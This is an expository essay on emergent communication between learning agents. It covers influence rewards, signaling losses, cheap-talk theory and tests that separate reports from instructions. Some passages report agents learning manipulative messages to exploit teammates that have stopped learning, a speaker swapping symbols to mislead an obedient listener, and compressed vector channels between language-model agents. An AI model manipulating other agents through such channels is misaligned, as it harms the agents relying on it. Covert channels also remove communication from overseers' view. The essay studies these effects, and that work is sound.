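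*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested for errors of this kind. A diffusion language model starts from a blanked-out text and fills it in over repeated passes. Partway through this process, the sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver used while working on its own text. The researchers trained this channel by supervised learning, with the correct answers supplied, and left the language models unchanged. They did not use reinforcement learning.

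| Task | Test examples | Accuracy with no message | With the right message | With another example's message | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of made-up facts | 2,000 | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | +63.6 (61.5 to 65.8) |
| Looking up a code | 1,024 | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | +100.0 |
| Science questions, with the facts split between agents | 1,000 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | +34.0 (30.7 to 37.2) |

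Wherever possible, the replacement message came from an example with a different answer. This is the harsher kind of swap, and it helps explain why scores in two of the tasks were lower with the replacement than with no message. On the science questions, they were 25.8 points lower. Under Zhang and Emu's calculation, this difference would count as the effect of a message without the right content, but much of it is probably the effect of the wrong content.

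More direct evidence comes from changing a single fact on the sender's side while keeping the receiver's input the same. In the chains of made-up facts, the receiver then changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. In the lookup task, it gave the new answer every time. Confusion alone could hardly make the receiver's answers match the new fact so often.

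Listeners can follow wrong content as well as right content, and average accuracy can hide this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had copies of Qwen3-4B answer medical questions separately and then revise their answers after reading another copy's reasoning. As a control, the copies also revised without a message, which separates the message's effect from the benefit of a second attempt. In 116 cases where the receiver was wrong and the sender was right, the receiver corrected itself 80% of the time with the message and 7% without it. In another 116 cases where the receiver was right and the sender was wrong, the receiver kept its right answer 42% of the time with the message and 98% without it. Estimated accuracy across all questions was 70.9% with the message and 70.3% without it.

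These content effects don't show whether a message was a report or an instruction. In Gazzaev and colleagues' lookup task, one agent knows which of ten slots it needs but not the codes, and the other has the codes but doesn't know which slot is needed. The opening message could mean "my slot is number 3" or "look up number 3", and the reply could mean "the code is 7" or "answer 7". Under either reading, swapping the opening message sends the second agent to the wrong slot, and swapping the reply makes the first agent give the wrong code.

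## Whether a message that influences a listener must inform it

The language models that revised their medical answers often followed wrong messages as well as right ones, so a message's influence on them was poor evidence that it was worth following. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence is better evidence in agents that learn from their own rewards, because such agents should learn to ignore messages that don't help them. If so, designers could get agents to inform each other just by rewarding them for influence.

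### The influence reward and the argument behind it

The agents in the apple games have one policy for acting and another for sending symbols. Jaques and colleagues train the acting policy only on e, the reward from the game. They train the symbol policy on

r = αe + βc

where α and β are weights and c is the influence reward. For a speaker k, the influence reward is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

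The sum runs over the other agents, and sⱼ is agent j's view of the game. Each term is the KL divergence that one-step CIC averages over messages, computed only for the symbol that agent k sent. An agent therefore gets a larger reward for symbols that move the others further from their average behavior.

Jaques and colleagues argue that a symbol that influences a listener must contain information useful to it. They reason that the listener can ignore a symbol that has no value, because nothing compels it to act on one. Since only the game reward trains the listener's actions, training should make them depend on a symbol only where this raises its reward. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could use its physical actions to influence others in an uncooperative way, but they think a message channel avoids this problem.

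The conclusion depends on the unstated conditions that the listener has trained long enough to learn which symbols are worthless and that the speaker still behaves as it did during that training. It also depends on what "useful" means, because a symbol can help a listener without reporting anything the speaker has observed.

### What the apple games showed

The agents in both games get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. They can also fire a beam, which reduces their own reward by 1 and that of any agent it hits by 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. Each agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all of them get more if everyone cooperates.

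Ordinary agents without a channel ended with a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while agents whose symbols earned the influence reward ended with 166 and 951. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the speakers learned what to send from the influence reward alone. Agents with a channel but no influence reward did worse for most of training. The influence reward helped the group, but the reason is less certain because the symbol and action policies share most of their network. The extra reward may have improved the shared layers as well as the messages.

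Jaques and colleagues also found that, across 100 training conditions with different settings and random seeds, agents that were more strongly influenced by messages earned more apples. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Above-average influence occurred at fewer than 10% of steps, which also fits the argument.

This is reasonable evidence that the messages helped, at least in Cleanup. In Harvest, a linear relationship with influence accounts for only 12% of the variance in reward. The correlation across training conditions could also exist because good settings produce agents that both respond more to their inputs and harvest better. A better test would have been to replace the symbols at influential moments and count the apples the listener then collected.

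One case from a related experiment, in which the agents could see each other's actions but had no channel, supports the argument more directly. An agent that earned the influence reward moved only when chasing an apple, so its movement revealed apples outside a neighbor's view, and the neighbor changed its plans. The agent gained influence by making its behavior informative, although nobody had rewarded it for being informative.

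Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker in their setting has nothing to gain by lying, because the agents meet repeatedly and one that sends unreliable information would lose its influence over time. They warn that this may not hold for agents that meet only once.

### Why a listener may keep following noise

The two-tunnel game shows how much the listener's own reward can do. Let p_L and p_R be the probabilities that the speaker sends A when the treasure is on the left and on the right. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that the listener goes left after A and after B. The average reward is then

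½ + ½ (p_L − p_R)(q_A − q_B)

*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (2006) derives the same product for a similar game in which speaking can carry a penalty. The first bracket measures how much the symbol depends on the treasure, and the second measures how much the listener depends on the symbol. If either is 0, communication adds nothing.

When the speaker picks the matching symbol four times in five, the first bracket is 0.6. The more often the listener follows the symbol, the higher its reward, up to 0.8 if it always does. Training therefore makes it follow the symbol, as expected from the argument.

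When the speaker tosses a coin, the first bracket is 0 and the reward is 0.5 whatever the listener does, so training gives the listener no incentive to start or stop following the symbol. A listener that learned to follow a reliable speaker would lose no reward by continuing to do so after the speaker switched to coin tosses. Reward training removes a response to a message only if the response lowers the reward, so a fully trained listener can follow pure noise.

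Many researchers add a bonus for varied behavior to training, which gives a listener a weak incentive to ignore noise. A listener that picks its tunnel at random after either symbol collects the full bonus, while one that always obeys the symbol gets none. In the Cleanup runs with the influence reward, the bonus had a weight of about 0.003, so on a choice between two tunnels it would be worth about 0.002 of the reward for one apple.

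A message can also be informative without influencing the listener. If the treasure is on the left in 60% of rounds, the listener should go left after either symbol unless the speaker is right more than 60% of the time. A speaker that is right 55% of the time gives information, but a sensible listener will not act on it.

### Listeners that have stopped learning

A new listener may respond to symbols arbitrarily because its network starts with random weights. A speaker can earn the influence reward for these responses before the listener has learned whether the symbols are useful.

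A listener that has finished training has a different weakness, because it can no longer learn to ignore a speaker that changes. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with teams of agents that move around a grid, either to cover as much of it as possible or to find paths to their goals. They first trained the whole team to cooperate by exchanging vectors of numbers. Then they replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it while holding the others' networks fixed.

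The newcomer learned to send manipulative messages and received significantly more reward than the cooperative team. Nobody had trained it to harm its teammates, but ignoring their rewards was enough to produce manipulation when the agents competed for limited resources. When the teammates resumed training, they learned to counteract the messages. A listener can therefore ignore messages only while it is still learning.

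The same can happen in the tunnel game. Suppose an obedient listener has stopped learning, and the speaker now earns 1 whenever the listener misses the treasure. The speaker will swap its two symbols, and because the listener still follows the old code, its average reward will fall to 0, worse than the 0.5 it would earn by guessing. Yet each symbol still carries a full bit of information about the treasure, and its causal influence, with equal weights on the two symbols, is still 1 bit.

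### A random symbol that helps both agents

Suppose two agents can lift a treasure only if they both enter the same one of two tunnels. A rival that can't receive their symbols waits in one tunnel and blocks the pair if they choose it. The agents can't rely on a habit because the rival would learn it. Without a channel, the best average reward they can guarantee is 0.25. Each picks a tunnel at random, so they meet half the time, and the rival is in the other tunnel in half of those cases.

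Now suppose the speaker tosses a coin, sends A for left or B for right, and enters the matching tunnel. If the listener follows the symbol, the agents always meet, and the rival blocks them only half the time. The average reward doubles to 0.5, so reward training will teach the listener to follow the symbol.

This symbol is useful and influential, and the listener may be perfectly trained, but the symbol conveys no observation. The speaker has seen nothing relevant that the listener hasn't, and a coin toss visible to both agents would work just as well. Like the speaker that announced its own random step, this one scores 0 on message–trajectory information and 1 bit on speaker consistency.

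The example doesn't refute Jaques and colleagues if information about the speaker's next move counts as useful. They seem to accept that it does, since they describe their influential agents as communicating about their own actions. But it shows that even when all the conditions of the argument hold, strong influence is evidence only that the listener benefits from following the symbol, and the benefit may come from coordinating the two agents' choices.

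### Speakers with interests of their own

Lazaridou and Baroni note that cheap talk is non-binding and impossible to verify, so a speaker can lie. If a speaker sends only what serves its own reward, listeners have reason to stop paying attention. In an early experiment that seemed to confirm this, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, 2018) had pairs of agents negotiate over how to divide a set of items. Selfish agents failed to use the cheap-talk channel to negotiate, while agents that also valued their partner's reward used it effectively.

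Economic theory makes a less absolute prediction. In a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel, the speaker sees a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the listener chooses a number y. The listener wants y to equal x, while the speaker wants it to equal x + b. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* equates the bias b with the misalignment between two agents' reward functions.

Suppose b is 0.1. The speaker can't credibly report x exactly, because it would always gain by exaggerating a little. It can credibly say whether x is below or above 0.3. The listener should then choose 0.15 for the low message and 0.65 for the high one. A speaker that sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to choose 0.4, halfway between the two, and speakers that see a lower or higher value prefer the honest message. The listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 without a message to 0.031. As b grows,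 the cutoff moves down, and at b = 0.25 it reaches 0, so no message can credibly influence the listener.

A listener that knows the speaker's policy and chooses the best response to it can't do worse on average with the channel than without it, because it could always ignore the message. Even when the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's, a message that changes this listener's choice does so because it is informative.

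In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) used a reinforcement learning algorithm as the speaker. It estimates the reward from sending each message at each value of x and favors the messages with the highest estimates. The listener always knows the speaker's current policy and responds to it perfectly. When the two had shared interests and x had 21 possible values, every run ended with at least 98% of the largest possible gain from communication, even if the speaker began by sending messages at random.

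With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the speaker never settled on a fixed code. It used the same message for high values of x, but for lower values it kept switching to the messages it had used for slightly higher ones, and the listener kept adjusting. The messages were still informative enough that both agents did better than in the theory's best equilibrium. These results depend on a listener that adapts instantly, or at least faster than the speaker. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower listener would receive less informative messages, because the speaker would be adapting to behavior that the listener had already changed.

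Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested how conflict affects communication between two learning agents. In their game, the listener chooses a point on a circle, and the speaker and listener each have a target they want that choice to land on. The angle between the targets sets the level of conflict, from 0 degrees for full cooperation to 180 for full competition. The speaker transferred less information as the angle grew, and from about 120 degrees the amount was negligible. Selfish agents can therefore learn to communicate if their interests overlap enough.

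"Emergent Communication under Competition" separates communication from manipulation, in which the speaker moves the listener for its own benefit. Measures of influence can't distinguish the two. In the paper's game, the speaker and the listener each have a target point on a circle. A listener that guesses at random misses its own point by 90 degrees on average. If the speaker gets the listener to land exactly on the speaker's point, the listener misses its own by the angle between them. The listener is then better off than if it had guessed when that angle is 60 degrees, but worse off when it is 120. Its choices depend on the messages equally strongly in both cases, so causal influence would be the same.

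Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that the agent with the advantage hid its proposals from its partner. This suggests that the earlier failure came from the bargaining position in that game as well as from selfishness.

### Rewarding speakers for influence or for signaling

A conflict of interest can't explain why the influence reward failed in Eccles and colleagues' experiments, because both agents always received the same reward. In the digit task, for example, both agents earned 1 if the listener named the sum of their digits and 0 otherwise.

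Rewarding the speaker for influence made no difference. None of 50 runs got past 0.2, the same as with ordinary training, although Eccles and colleagues had tried six weights for the influence reward, from 0.01 to 10. The speaker apparently never gained any influence over the listener, which corresponds to q_A − q_B being close to 0 in the tunnel formula. The listener then responds the same way to every symbol, so no symbol has more influence than another.

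Eccles and colleagues trace the failure to the weakness of CIC described earlier, which is that for a fixed listener, the most influential speaker need not report anything it sees. In the digit task, the listener can't see the speaker's digit, so the symbols that influence it most are the same whether the speaker sees a 3 or an 8. In the tunnel game with an obedient listener, the influence reward is never higher for a perfect reporter than for a speaker that tosses a coin. The coin-tosser gets the maximum of 1 bit, while the reporter gets 1 bit with listener weighting and 0 with speaker weighting.

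Their alternative for speakers rewards messages that depend on what the speaker has seen. They add a training loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

L_signal = −H(m) + λ (H(m | x) − H_target)²

Here H(m) − H(m | x) is message–trajectory information, and λ is a weight. (The formula follows the paper's algorithm; the paper's printed equation puts λ on the first term.) The loss is small when messages vary a lot between situations and only a fixed amount within each one. Maximizing message–trajectory information alone worked badly. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the speaker gets stuck in its first code, because to switch from always sending A to always sending B in some situation, it must pass through a stage of sending both equally often. The target entropy leaves the speaker enough randomness to make such changes.

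For listeners, they add the negative of the distance between the action probabilities with and without messages:

L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

They tested both losses on the digits and on Treasure Hunt. The Treasure Hunt map is 24 squares wide and 18 high, with a horizontal tunnel near the top and another near the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top tunnel and stop just short of the bottom one, and the treasure lies at the end of one of these four. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. One agent walks along the bottom tunnel and can see the treasure but not reach it, while its partner starts in the top tunnel and searches. Each time the partner reaches the treasure, both agents earn a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears at the end of a random vertical tunnel. A game lasts 500 steps. The table shows the share of 50 runs that exceeded the thresholds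 for communication, which were 0.2 for the digits and 13 for Treasure Hunt.

| Added to ordinary training | Digits: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signaling loss | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both losses | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The influence reward did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt either. A version of the listening loss that covered only the latest symbol also failed to help, so the listener's ability to act on older messages seems to matter.

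In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues regularly calculated during training how much reward the best possible listener could gain from the current speaker's symbols, and how much the best possible speaker could gain from the current listener. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signaling loss, and the speaker's rose first with the listening loss. This fits the tunnel formula, in which each agent has something to learn only if the other agent's bracket is not 0. Either loss makes one bracket non-zero, and ordinary reward training can then teach the agents the rest.

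Villanger and Bojesen (2024), in *An Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, tested how well speakers learn to communicate from the signaling loss alone, without any reward. In one of their games, a guesser tries to find a three-letter sequence among 27 possibilities, and a partner that knows the answer replies to each guess with symbols. Perfect play scores 1, and the best possible play without messages scores about 0.11. Over 30 runs, speakers that learned only from the signaling loss reached 0.55, those that learned only from reward reached 0.69, and those that learned from both reached 0.78. Messages that merely differ between situations are thus useful, because the guesser can learn from its own reward what they mean. Rewarding the speaker still helps, perhaps by teaching it which differences matter most.

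The listening loss undermines the argument that influence implies useful information, because it rewards the listener for responding to symbols that don't help it. In the digit task, the loss had a weight of 0.01 and the bonus for varied actions a weight of 0.03. With the same weights in the tunnel game, a listener paired with a coin-tossing speaker would do best to go left 66% of the time after one symbol and 34% after the other. Without the loss, it would go left half the time after either symbol. A high causal influence in agents trained this way is therefore weak evidence that their messages carry information. Eccles and colleagues tested only cooperative agents, and they note that learning to signal and listen this way could make agents with partly conflicting interests easier to exploit through the channel.

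## Why high scores fit both a report and an instruction

When training has gone well, the speaker's symbol depends on what the speaker has seen, the listener responds to the symbol, and both earn more reward as a result. The symbol could still be either a report of what the speaker saw or an instruction about what the listener should do. The measures described so far give the same scores in both cases.

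### Definitions that can be tested

If the rules changed so that the agents earned their reward when the listener avoided the treasure, and both agents could see the change, "the treasure is on the left" and "go left" would no longer be interchangeable. When the treasure was on the left, a speaker that used A as a report would still send A, but a speaker that used A as an instruction would now send B, because the listener should go right.

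The speaker's message is a report if it changes with the speaker's observation while the act the speaker needs from the listener stays the same. It is an instruction if it changes with the needed act while the observation stays the same. The needed act is the one that would earn the speaker the most, and if the agents share a reward, it is also the listener's best act. A message can be partly a report and partly an instruction.

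The listener treats a message as a report if it combines the message with other information about the rewards, so that the same symbol can lead to different acts. If the symbol leads to the same act regardless of that information, the listener treats the message as an instruction. A speaker may send reports to a listener that treats them as instructions, and neither agent loses any reward until the rules change.

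A speaker can also announce its own next move, which is neither a report nor an instruction. An announcement changes with the speaker's next action while the speaker's observation and the act it needs from the listener stay the same. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) distinguishes two uses of signals. Some signals coordinate the listener's act with a state of the world. In the story of Paul Revere, one lantern in a Boston church tower meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant that they were coming by sea. Other signals coordinate the acts of two agents with each other, as when one partner in the Battle of the Sexes decides where to go and then tells the other.

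An announcement of what the speaker will do can be as hard to tell from an instruction as a report is. When two agents have to enter the same tunnel to lift a treasure together, "I am going left" is true in exactly the rounds where "go left" is the right instruction. In the random-payoff games of Lowe and colleagues, the two messages fit different rounds, because the best reply to "I will play 1" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2.

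In *Convention* (1969), his book on signaling games, the philosopher David Lewis drew a similar line between indicative signals, which describe how things are, and imperative signals, which direct the listener to act. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) describes his criterion as who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the listener must work out what to do and the speaker needn't, imperative if the speaker works it out and the listener simply acts, and neutral if both descriptions fit. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a criterion based on information, which Kevin Zollman proposed in 2011. An indicative carries perfect information about the state but not about the act, and an imperative carries perfect information about the act but not about the state.

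### One bit about the treasure and one about the tunnel

When the agents in the two-tunnel game use a perfect code, each side the treasure can be on has its own symbol, and each symbol leads to its own tunnel. The symbol carries 1 bit about the treasure's side and 1 bit about the tunnel entered. Because these amounts are equal, the symbol is neither indicative nor imperative by Zollman's criterion.

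In a reporting pair of agents, the speaker names the side the treasure is on, and the listener works out that it should go there. In an instructing pair, the speaker works out which tunnel the listener should take and names it, and the listener obeys. In both pairs, the speaker sends A when the treasure is on the left and B when it is on the right, and the listener goes left after A and right after B.

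Every measure except the message input norm, which depends on the weights inside the listener's network, uses only the agents' policies and the frequency of each situation. These are identical for the two pairs, so the scores must be identical too. Message–trajectory information, instantaneous coordination, and causal influence with equal weights are each 1 bit, while context independence and average reward are both 1. Speaker consistency depends on the speakers' idle steps, but not on which pair they belong to. If both speakers step toward the treasure, their symbol A also fits the announcement "I am about to step left".

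Interventions don't distinguish the pairs either. If the experimenter moves the treasure from left to right, both speakers switch from A to B. If the experimenter swaps A for B on its way to the listener, both listeners go right, one because it concludes the treasure is there and the other because it follows the instruction. These interventions show that in both pairs the treasure's position affects the symbol and the symbol affects the listener's choice.

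We can't tell from the agents' mistakes whether a symbol is a report or an instruction, although mistakes can make it carry different amounts of information about the treasure and the tunnel entered. Suppose the speaker picks the matching symbol four times in five, and the listener always follows it. The symbol carries 0.278 bits about the treasure and 1 bit about the tunnel entered, so it looks like an instruction. If the speaker is perfect and the listener follows the symbol only four times in five, the figures are reversed and the symbol looks like a report. The difference shows only which agent makes the mistakes. A speaker can misreport the treasure's position as easily as it can name the wrong tunnel, and a listener can fail to act on either a report or an instruction.

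### The match between states and best acts

The two readings are impossible to separate in the tunnel game because each position of the treasure has exactly one best tunnel, and no tunnel is best for both positions. More generally, let b(s) be the listener's best act in state s. If b pairs states and acts one to one, then for any speaker, reliable or not,

I(m; s) = I(m; b(s))

If each state has one best act for the listener, whatever else varies, and no two states share a best act, a message carries exactly as much information about the state as about the best act. The rule "send m in state s" then produces the same messages as the rule "send m when the best act is b(s)".

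The state and the correct action match one to one in Revere's lantern signal, if each invasion route calls for its own defense, and in many games that researchers use to train neural networks. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) studies a reconstruction game in which the speaker sees an object and the listener has to reproduce it from the message. Each object has six attributes with ten possible values each, so there are a million possible objects, or 19.9 bits if all are equally likely. The state and the correct answer are the same object, so any information the message carries about one is also about the other.

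Training in that game can't favor either reading. Rita and colleagues show that the agents' training loss is the sum of two terms. One is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known, and the other is the gap between the listener's guesses and the best possible guesses from that message. If the listener always guesses as well as possible, the speaker can reduce the loss only by making its messages carry more information about the objects. Even in what Rita and colleagues call an unambiguous code, where each message refers to a single object, a message could mean "this is object 52" or "answer 52".

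The ambiguity can remain when the code is incomplete. Suppose there are three tunnels, equally likely to hold the treasure, but only two symbols. The speaker sends A for the left tunnel and B for the middle or right one, and the listener goes left after A and to the middle after B. The symbol carries 0.918 bits about the treasure's position and the same amount about the tunnel the listener enters. B determines the act but leaves the treasure's position open, so Zollman's criterion would count it as imperative. But B could just as well be the report "not on the left", which the listener answers by trying the middle tunnel out of habit.

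### The symbols of a Treasure Hunt pair

Treasure Hunt allows a look at a code that two agents developed through training. Eccles and colleagues call the agent that can see the treasure the finder and the one that can reach it the collector. From the 50 pairs trained with both the signaling and the listening loss, they picked the pair with the median final reward. They had it play 100 games and recorded where the treasure was whenever the finder sent each of its five symbols, as well as how the collector moved. The tunnels are numbered from the left, and the table combines the first two:

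| Finder's symbol | Treasure in tunnel 1 or 2 | Treasure in tunnel 3 | Treasure in tunnel 4 | Collector moves left | Collector moves right | Collector moves up | Collector moves down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% | 46% | 5% | 46% | 14% | 34% |
| 1 | 71% | 22% | 7% | 26% | 5% | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 11% | 14% | 75% | 3% | 32% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 9% | 4% | 78% | 9% |
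| 4 | 55% | 24% | 20% | 9% | 3% | 14% | 73% |

Symbol 2 is the clearest. When the finder sends it, the treasure is in the last tunnel 75% of the time, and about 1.17 bits of uncertainty about the tunnel remain, compared with 2 bits if all four tunnels were equally likely. Eccles and colleagues write that the finder "reports whether there is treasure in that tunnel". The instruction "go to the last tunnel" fits the figures as well as this natural description does. The remaining 25% could be false reports or bad instructions. Training probably caused some of these errors, because the signaling loss aimed for 0.8 nats of randomness, half the maximum, in the finder's choice of symbol in each situation.

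Symbol 2 can hardly be an order to make one particular move. After it, the collector moves right much more often than left, but it also moves up 48% of the time and down 17%. Such an order would also be of little use, because the finder sees only the squares around it and usually doesn't know where the collector is or which move would bring the collector closer to the treasure. An instruction to go to a particular tunnel works from anywhere on the map. Each position of the treasure has one best tunnel to go to, so instructions of this kind match reports like "the treasure is in the last tunnel" one to one.

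Symbols 1 and 3 go with almost the same treasure positions, so as reports about the treasure they mean nearly the same thing. But the collector moves up 78% of the time after symbol 3 and only 20% of the time after symbol 1, when it mostly moves down. The pair with the highest reward also uses two symbols, 0 and 2, for similar treasure positions, but its collector mostly moves up after symbol 0 and down after symbol 2.

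Symbols 1 and 3 could be instructions meaning "go down" and "go up". They could also be reports about something other than the treasure's position, such as whether the collector has just taken a treasure and has to climb back out. Or the symbols may not affect these moves. The finder receives the collector's messages and can see the collector when it reaches the bottom of a nearby tunnel, so the finder's choice of symbol may depend on what the collector is already doing. Eccles and colleagues counted which symbols and moves occurred together, and those counts can't show whether the symbol or the move came first.

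The override test described in the first section shows that the symbol it used, presumably symbol 2 in the median pair, influences the collector. When the channel carried only that symbol, the collector's average time to get near the bottom of the matching tunnel fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. In the best pair it fell from 85.4 to 41.3. The symbol evidently draws the collector to the tunnel whether or not the treasure is there.

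A collector that believed a false report would go to the tunnel, and so would a collector that followed an instruction. On arrival, a collector that took the symbol as a report could see that the tunnel was empty and might leave, while one that took it as an instruction might stay. But Eccles and colleagues stopped measuring three squares from the bottom, where the collector can't yet see whether there is any treasure. This was a sensible place to measure the effect of the message, since the sight of the treasure could not have guided the collector. It is also just before the two readings begin to predict different behavior.

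### What each measure leaves undecided

Each measure relates the message to a different variable, so a high score leaves a different question open:

| Measure | What it relates the message to | What a high score leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | The speaker's own next action | Whether the speaker is announcing its move, or chooses both its move and its symbol because of something it saw |
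| Context independence | Concepts in the speaker's input | Whether a symbol names the concept or the act that the concept calls for |
| Message–trajectory information | Everything the speaker has observed, done and received | Which part of this the message depends on, and whether it matters only because it determines the listener's best act |
| Instantaneous coordination | The listener's next action | Whether the message caused the action, and whether the speaker had seen anything relevant |
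| Causal influence of communication | The listener's action probabilities in one situation | Whether the listener works out a fact from the symbol or performs an act tied to it |
| Reward gain from a channel | The agents' reward | Whether the listener gained by learning a fact, following an instruction or predicting its partner's move |
| Content effect | The listener's success with this round's message and with another round's | Whether the helpful content was a fact or a recommended act |

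In Bogin and colleagues' grid world, the goal the speaker sees is the listener's task, so the string for "two yellow" can be a report of that goal or an order to collect two yellow blocks.

High message–trajectory information combined with high causal influence rules out a speaker that tosses a coin and a listener that ignores the channel, but the reporting pair and the instructing pair still get the same scores. Lowe and colleagues wrote of such distinctions that "New metrics need to be developed to evaluate these possibilities." They advise testing each link by intervention, but in a game with a one-to-one match this can't distinguish reports from instructions, because an experimenter who moves the treasure also changes the best tunnel.

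### Does the symbol simply do both jobs?

A skeptic could reply that the symbol in such games is both a report and an instruction, so there is no fact about which one it really is. Lewis's account supports this. As Franke explains in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Lewis gave each signal in a working code two meanings. Its indicative meaning is the set of states in which the speaker sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. After describing who does what and when, Lewis remarked that "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". Huttegger says that signals in these games refer to pairs of a state and an act, and that the games "do not have enough structure" to make the signals only reports or only instructions. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, calls the resulting meanings "functionally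 ambiguous".

The reply is right for very simple learners. A speaker that learns by drawing balls from urns has no urn for "the treasure is on the left but should be avoided", so there is no fact about what it would send then. The definitions of report and instruction don't apply to this speaker, and its symbol serves as both in the only sense available.

Two neural networks can behave identically in training but differently when an input that was constant in training changes. Suppose a listener's network has an input g, which is 1 when the treasure is worth finding and −1 when the listener should avoid it, and an input x, which is 1 for symbol A and −1 for symbol B. One network computes y = 3x and another computes y = 3xg, and each goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−y). If g is always 1 in training, both go left 95% of the time after A and 5% after B, so they get the same score on every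 measure based on their behavior. When g becomes −1, the first still goes left 95% of the time after A, as if following an instruction. The second goes left only 5% of the time, as if it had learned where the treasure was and avoided it.

The two networks thus treat the symbol differently, and the difference would matter if the agents faced a new situation. Both earned the same reward, so which one a training run produces depends not on reward but on the random initial weights and the architecture. In a game with a one-to-one match, the skeptic is therefore right that the agents haven't learned to report or to instruct, but wrong to conclude that their symbols would work equally well as either if the game changed.

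A subtler objection is that any instruction can be reworded as a report. "Go left" becomes "left is your best move", a fact the speaker has worked out. Chen faces a similar objection to his own model of the distinction, that every signal could be interpreted as indicative, and he doesn't dispute that this interpretation is legitimate. The definitions above stipulate that a message is an instruction if it changes with the best act while the observation is held fixed, however it is translated. People can still disagree about the wording, but the two kinds of message predict different behavior.

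The conclusions we can draw about a signal's meaning depend on which variables happen to change. Huttegger discusses the alarm calls of California ground squirrels, which seem to have one call for predators on the ground and another for predators in the air. Ground predators usually approach slowly and birds of prey quickly, so the type of predator and the urgency of the response usually go together. But observers found that the squirrels sometimes give the ground call for a distant bird and the air call for a ground predator that is already close. These exceptions are good evidence that the air call doesn't simply mean "bird of prey". Huttegger suggests that the call for slow threats is indicative and the call for fast ones imperative, but we can't tell from the exceptions whether the air call means "danger is close" or "run", because squirrels nearly always need to run from a close predator.

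## Tests that tell a report from an instruction

An experimenter who builds the game can mismatch the state of the world and the best act in half of all rounds, instead of waiting for exceptions like the squirrels'. They can then distinguish a report from an instruction by comparing at least two existing measures.

### A two-tunnel game with crossed wires

Suppose the listener now presses one of two buttons instead of walking into a tunnel. Button 1 normally opens the left tunnel and button 2 the right one. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, the wires are crossed and each button opens the other tunnel. A lamp shows the listener whether the wires are straight or crossed. Both agents earn 1 if the listener opens the tunnel with the treasure.

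Suppose a speaker sees only where the treasure is and sends A for left and B for right. After A, the listener presses button 1 if the wires are straight and button 2 if they are crossed. After B, it does the reverse, so it finds the treasure every time. The symbol carries 1 bit of information about the treasure's location but none about the button, because the listener presses each button equally often after either symbol.

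Suppose the speaker also sees the lamp and sends A whenever button 1 is the correct one. The listener can then ignore the lamp and press the button the symbol indicates, and again the pair never fails. The symbol now carries 1 bit about the correct button but none about the treasure's location, because A goes with treasure on the left when the wires are straight and on the right when they are crossed.

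| Measure | Speaker reports the treasure | Speaker names the button |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the treasure (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Information about the button pressed, or IC (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Information about the button, given the lamp (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Message–trajectory information (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| CIC, listener weighting or equal weights (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Context independence, with treasure positions as concepts | 1 | 0.25 |
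| Average reward | 1 | 1 |

This game is a thought experiment, and the figures come from the formulas, not from trained agents or a published paper.

Instantaneous coordination (IC) separates the two codes because it pools the rounds, the same weakness that made it miss listening under random payoffs. Causal influence (CIC) holds the state of the lamp fixed. Whichever code the pair uses, a listener that sees straight wires expects A and B equally often and presses a different button after each. Knowing what the listener knows removes the difference between the codes. (With speaker weighting, CIC is 0 for both, because the speaker is perfectly predictable.)

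The experimenter still needs CIC to distinguish a listener that ignores the symbol from one that combines it with the lamp. Both have an IC of 0, but only the second has a positive CIC.

In this game, the speaker and the listener must agree on the code to do better than guessing. If the speaker reports the treasure and the listener treats the symbol as a button number, they succeed only when the wires are straight, and their average reward is 0.5, the same as guessing. The opposite mismatch also averages 0.5. So if a pair earns close to 1, testing either agent shows whether both treat the symbol as a report or an instruction. To test the listener, the experimenter holds the symbol fixed and switches the lamp. Only a listener that takes the symbol as a report changes buttons. To test the speaker, the experimenter crosses the wires without moving the treasure and checks whether the symbol changes.

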